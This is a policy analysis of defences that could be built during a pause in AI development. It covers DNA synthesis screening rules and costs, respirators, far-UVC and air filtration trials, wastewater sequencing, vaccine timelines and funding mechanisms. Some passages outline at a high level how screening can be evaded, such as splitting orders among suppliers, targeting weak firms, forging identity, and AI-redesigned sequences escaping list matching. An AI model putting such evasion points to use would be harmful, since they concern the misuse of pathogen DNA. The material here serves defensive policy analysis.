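- Suppliers must check customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. They must keep records for at least eight years.
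- The screening software must pass tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will also send trial orders to see what gets through.
- Flagged orders go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The main change from 2024 is that NIST will test suppliers that previously vouched for themselves. The policy takes effect in stages and applies fully from October 2027.

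The policy leaves several gaps. Private companies and individuals without federal money can still buy from any supplier, and a supplier that serves only them need not screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), relaying a report by the journal *Science*, quotes Esvelt's concern that screening may miss a dangerous order divided among several suppliers. Gronvall adds that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy these machines back, but the policy does not require them to. She also points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch.

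Two bills in Congress would extend screening to customers without federal funding. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says the Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the Senate bill would apply to every supplier selling to US customers, with audits and test orders. NTI wants Congress to merge it with the House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the combined bill early in 2027. California is considering a similar law, but Gammack thinks buyers could easily get around it by ordering from another state.

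Screening rules outside the US are less advanced. The UK published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory for suppliers in the EU. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. But IFP put the US share of the market at about 40 percent, so a supplier could ignore US rules and still do a good deal of business elsewhere.

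### Cost and time to near-universal coverage

Nobody has published a total cost for screening every order, but the cost of human review can be roughly estimated. Suppose suppliers worldwide receive 10 million orders a year, which is a guess, and software flags 1 percent of them. If a specialist costing $100 an hour spends an hour on each flagged order, review costs $10 million a year and needs about 60 full-time staff. If the software flags 10 percent and each takes two hours, review costs $200 million a year and needs more than 1,100 staff. The higher figure is a quarter of the cost of a hundred spare transformers, though it excludes software, customer checks and government testing.

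Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, although some tasks lack the small amounts they need. The new US policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

The table gives estimates of how long coverage would take. The first date is official, the third is Sentinel Bio's target, and the others are judgements.

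| Coverage | Date | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers to federally funded US researchers | October 2027 | NIST gets enough money and staff |
| All suppliers selling in the United States | 2029 | Congress acts in 2027, and the rules and compliance take a year each |
| More than 80 percent of suppliers worldwide | 2030 | Other countries adopt similar rules |
| Nearly all suppliers and benchtop machines | Late 2030s | Owners replace machines sold before the rules |

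The last row assumes that a benchtop machine lasts ten years, so one sold in mid-2027 would work until mid-2037. A compulsory buyback could take these machines out of use several years earlier.

Sentinel's other target is for 90 percent of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80 percent of suppliers screen orders, and each of those has a 90 percent chance of catching a dangerous one, a randomly chosen supplier would catch it 72 percent of the time. If a buyer tried five suppliers and the checks were independent, there would be an 81 percent chance that at least one let the order through and a 99.8 percent chance that at least one caught it. Refusals alone would therefore often fail to stop a persistent buyer, but reporting every refusal would almost certainly alert the authorities. This is why Monrad and colleagues want better ways of passing such warnings to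 law enforcement. They also want buyers to be unsure which suppliers are weak, because a buyer who knew which firms did not screen would need only one attempt.

### Which parts would survive better AI

Matching orders against a list ranked near the bottom of the twelve defences compared earlier. But the parts of a full screening system differ, so the table places each one separately, on the assumption that it works as intended today.

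| Part of the system | Place on the spectrum | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty on every supplier | Mostly robust | Better AI does not give the buyer an unregulated supplier, but other countries may |
| Records and reports to the authorities | Mostly robust | They help investigators trace a buyer, provided that someone has noticed the order |
| Customer checks | Intermediate | They work whatever the sequence, but AI can help a buyer forge an identity |
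| Locks on benchtop machines | Intermediate | They stop ordinary users, but a skilled attacker may defeat them |
| Predicting what a sequence does | Fairly sensitive | Design tools may improve faster than the predictions |
| Matching against known sequences | Sensitive | A redesigned sequence may resemble nothing on the list |

The last row needs a qualification, because a novice who uses AI only for laboratory advice still orders the DNA of a known pathogen, however good the advice is. Matching would work as well against that person after AI development resumed as it does now. Matching is less useful when AI also redesigns the sequence. Hindustan Times reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Designing a harmful human virus would be much harder, but the result shows that AI can now design more than single proteins.

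A compute cap would slow the development of the large general-purpose models that novices turn to for advice, although existing models would remain available. It might do little about design tools, because these can be relatively small models trained on genetic data, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains. Lawmakers would have to set a separate and much lower limit for biological models, or rely on screening to keep up with them.

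If Congress acted at the start, a three-year delay beginning now would be long enough to bring every supplier in the US market under the rules and test their systems repeatedly. Sequence matching would still need updates for as long as design tools improve. Monrad and colleagues, who have spent years promoting screening, accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped and say they would then put less effort into it. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more spent on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for outbreaks of any origin.

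## Protection against pandemics of unknown origin

Some dangerous DNA orders will get past screening, and new pathogens also emerge naturally. Respirators, cleaner indoor air and broad genetic sequencing can help against a pathogen that nobody has seen before. Scientists usually have to identify a pathogen before they can develop vaccines and drugs against it, but governments can prepare to produce them quickly.

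Most of these defences aim to lower the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above one and shrinks when it is below. Measles has a reproduction number of about 15 among people with no immunity. Buterin thinks combining several defences could stop even a disease that contagious.

### Reusable respirators

An elastomeric respirator has a rubber or silicone facepiece that seals against the face, with replaceable filters that clean the inhaled air. US workplace rules give the half-face type a protection factor of 10, meaning a trained wearer with a good fit should inhale at most a tenth of the particles in the surrounding air.

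A respirator that cuts the inhaled dose by 90 percent cuts the risk of infection by less than that when the dose is high. The Wells-Riley equation, a standard model of airborne infection, gives the chance of infection as 1 − exp(−d), where d is the inhaled dose. If the dose without a respirator is 0.1, wearing one cuts the chance from about 10 percent to 1 percent. If the dose is 5, which might represent a long shift beside a very infectious patient, the chance falls only from 99 to 39 percent.

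People also have to keep the respirator on. Someone who wears it for half of their exposure still inhales 55 percent of the dose, so the protection factor falls from 10 to 1.8. Few people would wear one while eating or at home with their family. Respirators are therefore most useful for keeping hospitals, power stations and food supplies running during an outbreak.

If a respirator with spare filters cost $40, a reserve for 50 million essential workers would cost $2 billion. Governments would have to buy them in advance, because factories cannot expand quickly. Transformer's *The quest to build better defenses for AI risks* reports that most defences against pandemics would take between six months and several years to scale up. IFP has proposed that the United States keep a reserve of respirators ready for the first day of a pandemic, according to the newsletter oliviahelens, whose author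 helped write the proposal.

### Cleaner indoor air

Air cleaning can protect people who do not know an outbreak has begun. In *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) note that people spend about 90 percent of their time indoors and that the most contagious diseases tend to spread through the air. They compare air-cleaning methods by equivalent air changes per hour, which measures how much clean outdoor air would be needed to reduce live pathogens by the same amount.

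In a well-mixed room, the concentration of a virus is inversely proportional to the rate at which it is removed. A room with two air changes an hour would therefore need the equivalent of eight to cut the concentration to a quarter. The table gives examples from Lerner and colleagues' review.

| Method | Equivalent air changes per hour | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows and doors | Median of 28 in eight hospitals | Cheap to start, but heating and cooling can be expensive | Weather, noise and outdoor pollution |
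| Portable HEPA filter, which removes at least 99.97% of very small particles | About 12 in a laboratory test | Similar to an ultraviolet fixture, for less clean air | Noise, and people can turn it off |
| Ultraviolet light in the upper part of a room | 24 in hospital rooms | $900 to $1,600 per fixture | Ceilings must be higher than 8 feet |
| Far-UVC light throughout a room | 35 to 184 in a test chamber | $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 1,000 square feet | Long-term safety and air pollution |

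Far-UVC light has a wavelength of about 222 nanometres. It damages viruses and bacteria but penetrates human skin and eyes much less than ordinary germicidal ultraviolet, so the lamps can shine on people as well as on the air above them.

These rates describe how fast a method cleans air, but field trials have not consistently found that cleaning the air reduces infections. In Britain, researchers randomly assigned 48 care homes to receive HEPA filters and 47 to receive none. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes* reports that the filters did not measurably reduce winter respiratory infections. But the researchers counted a home as compliant if it used the filters at least 20 percent of the time, and staff mostly ran them on the lowest setting because of the noise. Two outside experts calculated that the filters provided one or two air changes an hour, compared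 with the five that US health officials recommend.

The trial, in which one resident kept switching his filter off to save electricity, is therefore weak evidence about what a well-run filter can do. It is more useful for judging what happens when governments hand out filters and leave busy staff to run them.

In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues tested conventional ultraviolet devices in four Australian care homes. They split each home into two zones and alternated which zone had its devices on. Infections were 9 percent lower with the devices on, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 23 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. A later, unplanned analysis of weekly infections found a 12 percent reduction. The devices were only in shared areas, so they could not stop infections in residents'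 own rooms.

A Danish trial of far-UVC produced a much larger effect. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ordinary care homes with one that had lamps in its common rooms and another that also had them in bedrooms. Infections needing hospital treatment were 88 percent less common in the home with lamps only in common rooms, and 31 percent less common in the home with lamps in both places. The 31 percent reduction could easily be due to chance.

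The lamps probably do not explain all of the 88 percent drop. The researchers did not assign homes at random, and the home with the best result cleaned its common rooms daily, more often than most of the others. More lamps were associated with a smaller benefit. The total also included urinary infections, yet it fell slightly more than respiratory infections alone, whereas cleaner air should have the opposite effect. At least one author is affiliated with the company that made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, by Nix, Meeker and colleagues, describes the plan for one in care homes.

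Researchers have not settled the safety of far-UVC either. Lerner and colleagues found only one long-term study in humans. It followed six eye doctors for a year and found no harm, but the doctors were exposed for less than seven hours a week. Hairless mice developed no visible skin abnormalities after 66 weeks at much higher doses. *Far-ultraviolet light causes direct DNA damage in human lung cells and tissues* reports damage in lung cells and windpipe tissue exposed directly to the light. Light from a ceiling lamp does not reach the inside of the lungs, so that finding matters more for medical treatments than for lamps in rooms.

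Air pollution is a more immediate concern, because far-UVC turns some of the oxygen in a room into ozone, which irritates the lungs. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a New York conference room, where four lamps raised ozone by 5 to 10 parts per billion. It found no significant increase with one lamp, although its averages show ozone rising by about 2.7 parts per billion relative to the lounge next door. The Danish homes had, on average, about five times as much far-UVC as the conference room did with one lamp. *The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry* reports that ozone in a simulated kitchen reached 11 times its level under ordinary lighting. Ventilation and carbon filters can remove some of the ozone.

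Far-UVC lamps are getting cheaper. *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* lists one model at $2,500 and another at $500. It responds to Damon Binder's argument that filters provide the same amount of clean air for less money. One of the Danish homes had about one lamp for every 16 square metres of common room. At that density, the roughly 9 billion square metres of US commercial buildings would need about 560 million lamps, costing $280 billion at $500 each, before installation. Treating the riskiest tenth of that space would cost about $28 billion. Until there is better safety evidence, Lerner and colleagues recommend upper-room ultraviolet and portable air cleaners for places where people spend much of their day.

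### Detecting a pathogen nobody is looking for

A PCR test, the usual laboratory test for Covid-19, looks for a known genetic sequence, so it can miss a new virus. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater or a nasal swab. Software compares these with known organisms and flags suspicious fragments, such as a piece of virus joined to DNA that laboratories use for genetic engineering.

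The best-known project of this kind in the United States is the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now called SecureBio Detection. In early 2025, its co-lead Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that within six months the project should catch an obviously engineered virus by the time it had reached roughly 1 percent of the population. His forecast did not cover viruses whose engineering is harder to spot.

One percent of Americans is about 3.4 million people. If infections doubled every three days, the virus would spread from 1 percent to half of the population in 17 days. Detecting it at 0.1 percent would give governments another ten days. Meeting Kaufman's target would therefore allow governments to reduce the harm from a fast pandemic but probably not to prevent one.

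By November 2025, the project was sampling wastewater at 31 sites in 19 cities and collecting 400 to 800 nasal swabs a week, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025). If 0.1 percent of people carried a virus, 600 random swabs would have a 45 percent chance of including at least one carrier, rising to almost 100 percent if 1 percent of people carried it. But people who agree to a swab in a few cities are not a random sample of the country, and sequencing could miss the virus in a carrier's swab.

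Wastewater covers far more people but contains a lot of material from other microbes. McLaren (2026), in *New preprint*, explains that how much this material obscures the virus can matter more than whom the sample covers, which is a problem even for wastewater from international flights. The type of virus also matters, as the Observatory found SARS-CoV-2 easy to detect and cold viruses harder.

Lungfish (2026), a group that shares sequencing results with US health departments, detected measles in the wastewater of two states before anyone had reported a case. This is good evidence that sequencing can give early warning, although a known virus like measles is easier to recognise than a new one. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites over two years, which give researchers a baseline for noticing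 something unusual.

A national detection system would be cheap compared with cleaning the air. IFP proposes spending $80 million a year, or about 24 cents per American, to add metagenomic sequencing to existing monitoring of travellers, wastewater and patients. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) calls on Congress to set legal requirements for how much of the country the system covers and how quickly it detects a threat.

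### How partial coverage changes the result

Buterin suggests three ways to reduce transmission. Better air might cut it 4x, immediately telling infected people to stay home might cut it 3x, and strengthening the immune system in the airways might cut it 1.5x. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission 18x. A reproduction number of 15 would fall to about 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink.

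Buterin offers the numbers as illustrations and gives no trial results to support them. Achieving the 3x would also take more than wastewater monitoring, which can detect an outbreak in a city but can't identify which people should stay at home. He has in mind devices that detect an infection within hours without the person having to take a test.

The 4x assumes that cleaner air reaches every place where people infect each other. If it reaches only a share c of transmission, the overall reduction from cleaner air is:

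1 / (1 − c × (1 − 1/4))

If half of transmission is covered, this reduction is 1.6x instead of 4x, and the combined reduction falls from 18x to 7.2x. The table also includes a less contagious disease with a reproduction number of 6.

| Share of transmission that cleaner air covers | Reduction from air | Combined reduction | Reproduction number, starting at 15 | Reproduction number, starting at 6 |
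|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0x | 18.0x | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 75% | 2.3x | 10.3x | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.6x | 7.2x | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 1.2x | 5.5x | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 0% | 1.0x | 4.5x | 3.3 | 1.3 |

To stop the disease whose reproduction number starts at 15, cleaner air would have to cover more than 93 percent of transmission. Stronger lamps in rooms that already have them would not make up for rooms that have none. Even if the air in the covered half were perfectly clean, the total reduction would be 9x and the reproduction number would still be about 1.7. Once a room's air is reasonably clean, further spending therefore does more good in buses, restaurants and homes that have no air cleaning.

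MRC-IDE's *Blueprint final report* reaches a similar result with a more detailed simulation, which puts far-UVC in schools, workplaces and leisure venues but not in homes. For a disease with a reproduction number of 2.5, covering 80 percent of that space with lamps that were 80 percent effective did not prevent an epidemic. Covering the riskiest places first did cut peak infections by up to about 60 percent, which could keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. For a disease with a reproduction number of 1.5, the same lamps prevented an epidemic once they covered at least 60 percent of the space, again starting with the riskiest places.

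Multiplying the reductions also assumes that the gaps in each measure affect different people. If the people in buildings with poor air also lack tests, the disease can keep spreading among them at close to its original rate.

### Fast vaccines and broad-spectrum drugs

The 100 Days Mission, which the UK launched during its G7 presidency in 2021, aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. For Covid-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first approval of a fully tested vaccine. Developers hope to save time by preparing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses. If a new virus from one of these families appeared, they would insert its genetic sequence into an already tested design and start production in factories kept on standby.

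Vaccines can save many lives even when they arrive late. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. But Transformer points out that the Omicron variant infected a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its detection, so a vaccine that took 100 days would have come too late for most of that wave.

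Slowing the spread of a disease allows more time for a vaccine to arrive. If each infection leads to the next in five days, there are 20 rounds of infection in 100 days. With a reproduction number of 2.1, new infections per round would grow over that time from 1,000 to more than a billion, if there were always enough people left to infect. With a reproduction number of 1.1, they would grow to about 6,700. Cleaner air and respirators can therefore be very useful even if they don't bring the reproduction number below one, as long as a vaccine is on its way.

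Broad-spectrum antivirals target features that many viruses share, so governments could stockpile them before an outbreak. Existing ones have modest effects. In a large trial, remdesivir, which its maker developed before Covid-19, cut hospital patients' median recovery time from 15 days to 10, but it did not clearly reduce deaths. IFP wants the US government to promise to buy better antivirals, since companies have little reason to develop drugs for a disease that may never appear. A new drug commonly takes about ten years to develop.

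Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat*, argue that designing a countermeasure is harder than designing a threat. An attacker can start from an existing pathogen, while a defender needs a treatment that hits its target, does not poison the patient and can be made in large quantities. Most AI-designed candidates fail at least one of these tests. To do better, AI would need data on toxicity and on how patients respond, which is often private or missing. They still want the US to prepare to design treatments in days and manufacture them in weeks.

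IFP argues that attackers mostly lack knowledge, while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment. AI supplies knowledge more easily than factories, so IFP expects it to speed up attacks more than defences. If that is right, a delay in AI development would hold back attackers more than defenders.

Defenders don't have to redesign physical barriers for each new pathogen, because a HEPA filter catches particles whatever their genes. Barriers also need no new data, clinical trials or emergency approval during an outbreak. An attacker could still respond with a more contagious pathogen. Lerner and colleagues expect engineered pathogens to make people shed more virus or to infect them at lower doses. A barrier that cuts transmission by a factor of four would still do so against such a pathogen in most settings, but the reproduction number would start higher, so defenders need a safety margin.

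### Threats that these defences would miss

Air cleaning and respirators do little against diseases that spread through water, insects, sex or contaminated food. Sequencing can detect some of these diseases, and vaccines can work against them, but each route needs its own barriers, such as clean drinking water or mosquito control.

A slow-acting disease can spread widely before anyone becomes ill. Doctors recognised AIDS only in 1981, decades after HIV had begun to spread among people. Cleaner air would still slow an airborne disease of this kind, since it works even when nobody has detected the disease. But a long infectious period gives each person more chances to infect others, and a vaccine might arrive after most people had caught the disease. Sequencing is particularly valuable here because it can detect a pathogen before symptoms appear, provided that infected people shed enough of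 it.

Mirror life would be harder to defend against. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. They thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away and recommended that nobody try to create them.

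Filters would catch airborne mirror bacteria, but the bacteria might also grow in soil and water. Standard sequencing would miss them because its enzymes cannot read mirror-image DNA. Buterin says his argument about disease does not cover mirror life, though he expects defences against it to be easier to work out. He does not describe any. Preventing the creation of mirror life looks much more promising than hardening against it, and a ten-year delay in AI development might end just as creating it became possible.

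Attacks on crops would bypass these defences too. Wheat rust, a fungal disease, spreads between fields on the wind, so indoor filters and respirators would not stop it. Farmers can plant more varied crops, breeders can develop resistant ones, and governments can store food. Breeding a new wheat variety often takes about a decade, so a three-year delay would mainly help with food reserves and monitoring.

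### What one, three and ten years could deliver

The estimates below are judgements that assume steady funding. Those for cleaner air also assume that the far-UVC trials go well or that building owners use filters and upper-room ultraviolet instead.

| Defence | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | Large orders placed, with the first deliveries to hospitals | Reserves for most essential workers | Reserves for most of the population |
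| Cleaner indoor air | Better equipment in some hospitals and care homes | Coverage of about 20% of transmission | Coverage of about 60%, if building rules require it |
| Metagenomic detection | Regular sampling in most large US cities | A national system with tested alarms | Similar systems in many countries |
| Rapid warnings to infected people | Trials of new devices | Use by about 30% of people | Use by about 60% of people |
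| Vaccines and drugs | More prototype vaccines in development | Tested prototypes for several virus families | Vaccines within 100 days for many families, and some new antivirals |

Buterin's figures give a rough idea of the effect. After three years, cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of about 1.2 and rapid warnings by a factor of about 1.25. Together they would lower a reproduction number of 2.5, similar to that of early Covid-19, to about 1.7. After ten years, the factors would be about 1.8 and 1.7, enough to lower the same reproduction number to about 0.8 without a vaccine. A disease as contagious as measles would still have a reproduction number of about 5, so people would also need respirators and a fast vaccine.

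## What turns extra years into finished defences

A delay gives defenders time but no money. A utility that cannot afford a spare transformer today still won't have one in three years unless somebody pays for it. The timetables for pandemic defences and infrastructure depend on money being available from the start, and recent history gives little reason to expect that.

### What the defences would cost

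Several of the largest plans lack cost estimates. The August 2026 report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues makes dozens of recommendations on biosecurity without costing them. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes stockpiles, disease monitoring and a reserve of control equipment for power and water companies. It warns that such measures "take years to build" but does not estimate their cost.

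The American Pandemic Preparedness Plan, which the White House published in September 2021, called for $65.3 billion over seven to ten years for vaccines, drugs, tests, protective equipment and disease monitoring. Congress never provided most of the money.

The table combines that plan with cost estimates from earlier in the report. It is a rough total for a three-year delay.

| Defence | Cost over three years | Basis |
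|---|---|---|
| US pandemic plan | $28 billion | The faster, seven-year pace |
| Air cleaning in the riskiest tenth of US commercial space | $28 billion | Far-UVC lamps at $500 each, before installation |
| A hundred spare large transformers | $0.8 billion | $8 million each |
| Human review of DNA orders worldwide | $0.6 billion | The higher estimate of $200 million a year |
| Expert help for every US community water system | $0.2 billion | 1,100 people for a year at $200,000 each |
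| Converting 100 million lines of code to Rust | $0.1 billion | IFP's full budget |

The total is about $58 billion, or $19 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it in AI data centres, so the annual cost of the defences would be about 5 percent of that. The total could easily be several times too low, because it leaves out new industrial controllers, hospital security and most work outside the United States.

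The largest private pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, so only part of the money will pay for defences. In March, OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in four areas, including these two. Its spending on those two areas will count towards the $25 billion.

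Late funding wastes time. Anthropic wants a funded programme to replace old equipment in critical infrastructure, modelled on earlier programmes that replaced equipment for national security reasons. In one of these, the US government told small phone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020, but the companies' eligible costs came to about $5 billion, and Congress did not cover the rest until December 2024. Many companies knew exactly what to remove but could not finish the work in those four years.

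### Who could pay

**Public budgets** are the obvious way to fund defences that protect everyone, but US governments usually approve them a year at a time. A company has little reason to build a sequencing laboratory for a customer that may cancel next year. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore propose a trust fund for disease monitoring that Congress would not have to renew each year, with contracts lasting five to ten years. The fund would release extra money automatically if an outbreak crossed a set threshold.

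**Levies on AI companies** would charge the firms whose products add to the risk. A 5 percent levy on $400 billion of investment would raise $20 billion a year, enough for the programme in the table. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests taxing relevant companies or raising capital gains tax, but to support people who lose their jobs to AI.

**Liability** gives companies a reason to spend their own money on security, because they would otherwise have to pay for the damage, but it raises no money in advance. It works poorly if the damage would exceed everything the company owns. Supporters disagree about how to treat companies that follow the rules. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would offer some liability protection to firms that go beyond basic biosecurity requirements, while Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal AI law should not by itself protect a developer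 from lawsuits.

**Insurance** can make customers adopt defences. Many insurers already require multi-factor login before selling a company cyber cover. But insurers avoid covering losses that could hit all their customers at once. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurance therefore gives companies less reason to prepare for these attacks than for smaller ones.

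**Purchase guarantees** can lead companies to develop products they otherwise would not. Suppose an antiviral costs $1 billion to develop and would earn $3 billion in an outbreak that has a 20 percent chance of occurring. Its expected earnings are $600 million, so no company would develop it. If the government promised to buy $500 million of the drug for a stockpile, expected earnings would rise to $1.1 billion, more than the development cost. Governments can also pay companies to keep capacity ready. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest copying the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which US airlines promise aircraft for emergencies and get preference for government business in return.

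A compute cap would reduce some of this money. If it halved spending on data centres, a levy on that spending would raise half as much. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge also depends on OpenAI's value. Claw Times (2026), a small news site, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion in March, which makes the pledge 19 percent of the stake. If a cap halved OpenAI's value, the pledge would be 38 percent of the stake. Governments could avoid part of the problem by taxing revenue from existing models, which a training cap would leave in use.

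### Four earlier races against time

The repair of computers before the year 2000 is the clearest case of people using time well. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers knew what to look for, and nobody could postpone the date. In February 1998, President Clinton put John Koskinen, a former budget official, in charge of a council to coordinate the work. Federal agencies had to repair their most important systems by 31 March 1999, nine months before the new year, and a congressional subcommittee graded them publicly. About 92 percent of the systems were ready by that deadline, and almost all were by December. The Commerce Department estimated that the repairs cost the country about $100 billion.

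Few serious failures followed, but some countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few. The repairs may therefore have prevented less damage than their cost suggests. The task was also easier than defending against attackers, who look for what defenders have missed.

Operation Warp Speed shows that guaranteed purchases can help get vaccines produced sooner. Companies normally wait for trial results before they build production lines for a vaccine. In 2020, the US government paid for doses or factories while trials were still running, so companies could build the lines during the trials. Pfizer paid for its own development, but in July the government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine, which they did in December.

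The programme had two named leaders and a target of 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. Getting the doses to patients was even slower. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but about 3 million had received a first dose by then. A similar programme for software would need to pay for installing repairs as well as writing them, especially as installation has been taking longer.

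Ee and Kraprayoon use China's zero-Covid policy as their example of wasted time. China had the vaccines, the factories and almost three years to use them, but the policy had no announced end date, so officials had no deadline for vaccinating the people most at risk. In late November 2022, only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. On 29 November the government announced a campaign to vaccinate more of them, and eight days later it lifted most restrictions. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center later estimated that about 1.9 million more people than usual died in the next two months.

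In the United States, preparedness funding fell once the Covid-19 emergency had passed. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe a pattern in which money for disease monitoring arrives during a crisis, too late to build the systems that would have detected it, and then disappears. The national wastewater monitoring system covers about 42 percent of the population and can give four to seven days' warning of a rise in cases, but it was built entirely with emergency money and has never had permanent funding. In August 2025, the US health department began cancelling almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been fastest to develop in 2020.

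### Deadlines, owners and targets

These cases suggest that a delay needs a credible end date. Without one, the work can be postponed from one year's budget to the next. But if the date is fixed, it might arrive before the defences are ready. If it moves until they are ready, as it can in Anthropic's current delay, which the company may extend, there is little pressure to finish them. Governments could set separate deadlines for the defences, well before the earliest date for resumption, as US agencies did in 1999.

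Each defence also needs someone who is responsible for it and has the power to complete it. The National Biosurveillance Integration Center has been responsible for coordinating US disease monitoring since 2007, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues judge it ineffective and want it to have the power to set binding data-sharing rules. CISA would be a natural choice to take responsibility for much of the infrastructure work, but it has lost almost a third of its staff.

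Targets should describe a working defence. A government could meet a target for vaccine doses while most sat in warehouses, or a target for security patches while few companies installed them. Targets for the number of elderly people vaccinated, or of power companies that can restart without their computers, would be harder to meet without reducing the risk.

### Whether one year can equal a hundred

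Covid-19 vaccines are a good test of Buterin's claim, quoted by Windows Central, that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred complacent ones. Developing a vaccine commonly takes about ten years. The first Covid-19 vaccine took 326 days, about 11 times as fast, and even that speed relied on years of earlier research into mRNA and coronaviruses.

War production gives a higher figure. American factories made about 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, more than 40 times as many. But the increase took five years, and in 1940, the first year of expansion, output only about tripled.

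Some steps take the same time however urgent the work is. If a share s of the work cannot go faster and emergency effort makes the rest 100 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/100)

| Share of the work that cannot go faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100x |
| 1% | 50x |
| 5% | 17x |
| 10% | 9x |
| 30% | 3x |

In the Covid-19 vaccine trials, participants waited three or four weeks between doses, and US regulators then wanted about two months of safety data. Even if every other step were instant, those waits of about three months would limit the speed-up of a ten-year vaccine project to about 40x. Power transformers have a similar limit, because a hundredfold speed-up would cut the 128-week wait for one to nine days, which is too short to make it.

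Buterin's ratio is more plausible for work that complacent people never do. Many French retailers left their refrigeration controllers online after August's public warning but disconnected them within weeks of the October attacks. A delay that prevented attacks might therefore also remove the urgency Buterin is counting on. His pause would start only after warning signs had appeared, when people would already be alarmed. People might get much less done per year under a cap imposed in calmer times.

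A speed-up of about ten times seems reasonable for work that mainly needs decisions and money, and perhaps two or three times for work that depends on factories or clinical trials. At those rates, one or two years of urgent work could be enough to disconnect exposed equipment and fill stockpiles, but not to replace most old controllers.

### Whether defenders need a delay

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", think governments should build defences without restricting AI development. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who believes AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it:

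- restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen
- puts the burden on companies whose tools could be misused, instead of on the people who misuse them
- bypasses the normal process of making laws, for example through an emergency order.

A compute cap would meet at least the first two criteria, and the third if a president imposed it alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions meant to keep an AI capability from spreading tend to grow. Nuclear controls could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but AI has no equivalent material, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A cheaper training method could still defeat the restrictions, and the damage would be greater if nobody had built other defences in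 the meantime.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is software security. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted these tools widely and had the advantage of full access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, as when computer worms first spread across the internet and teenagers could bring down major websites. Both researchers think government action might have reduced the harm.

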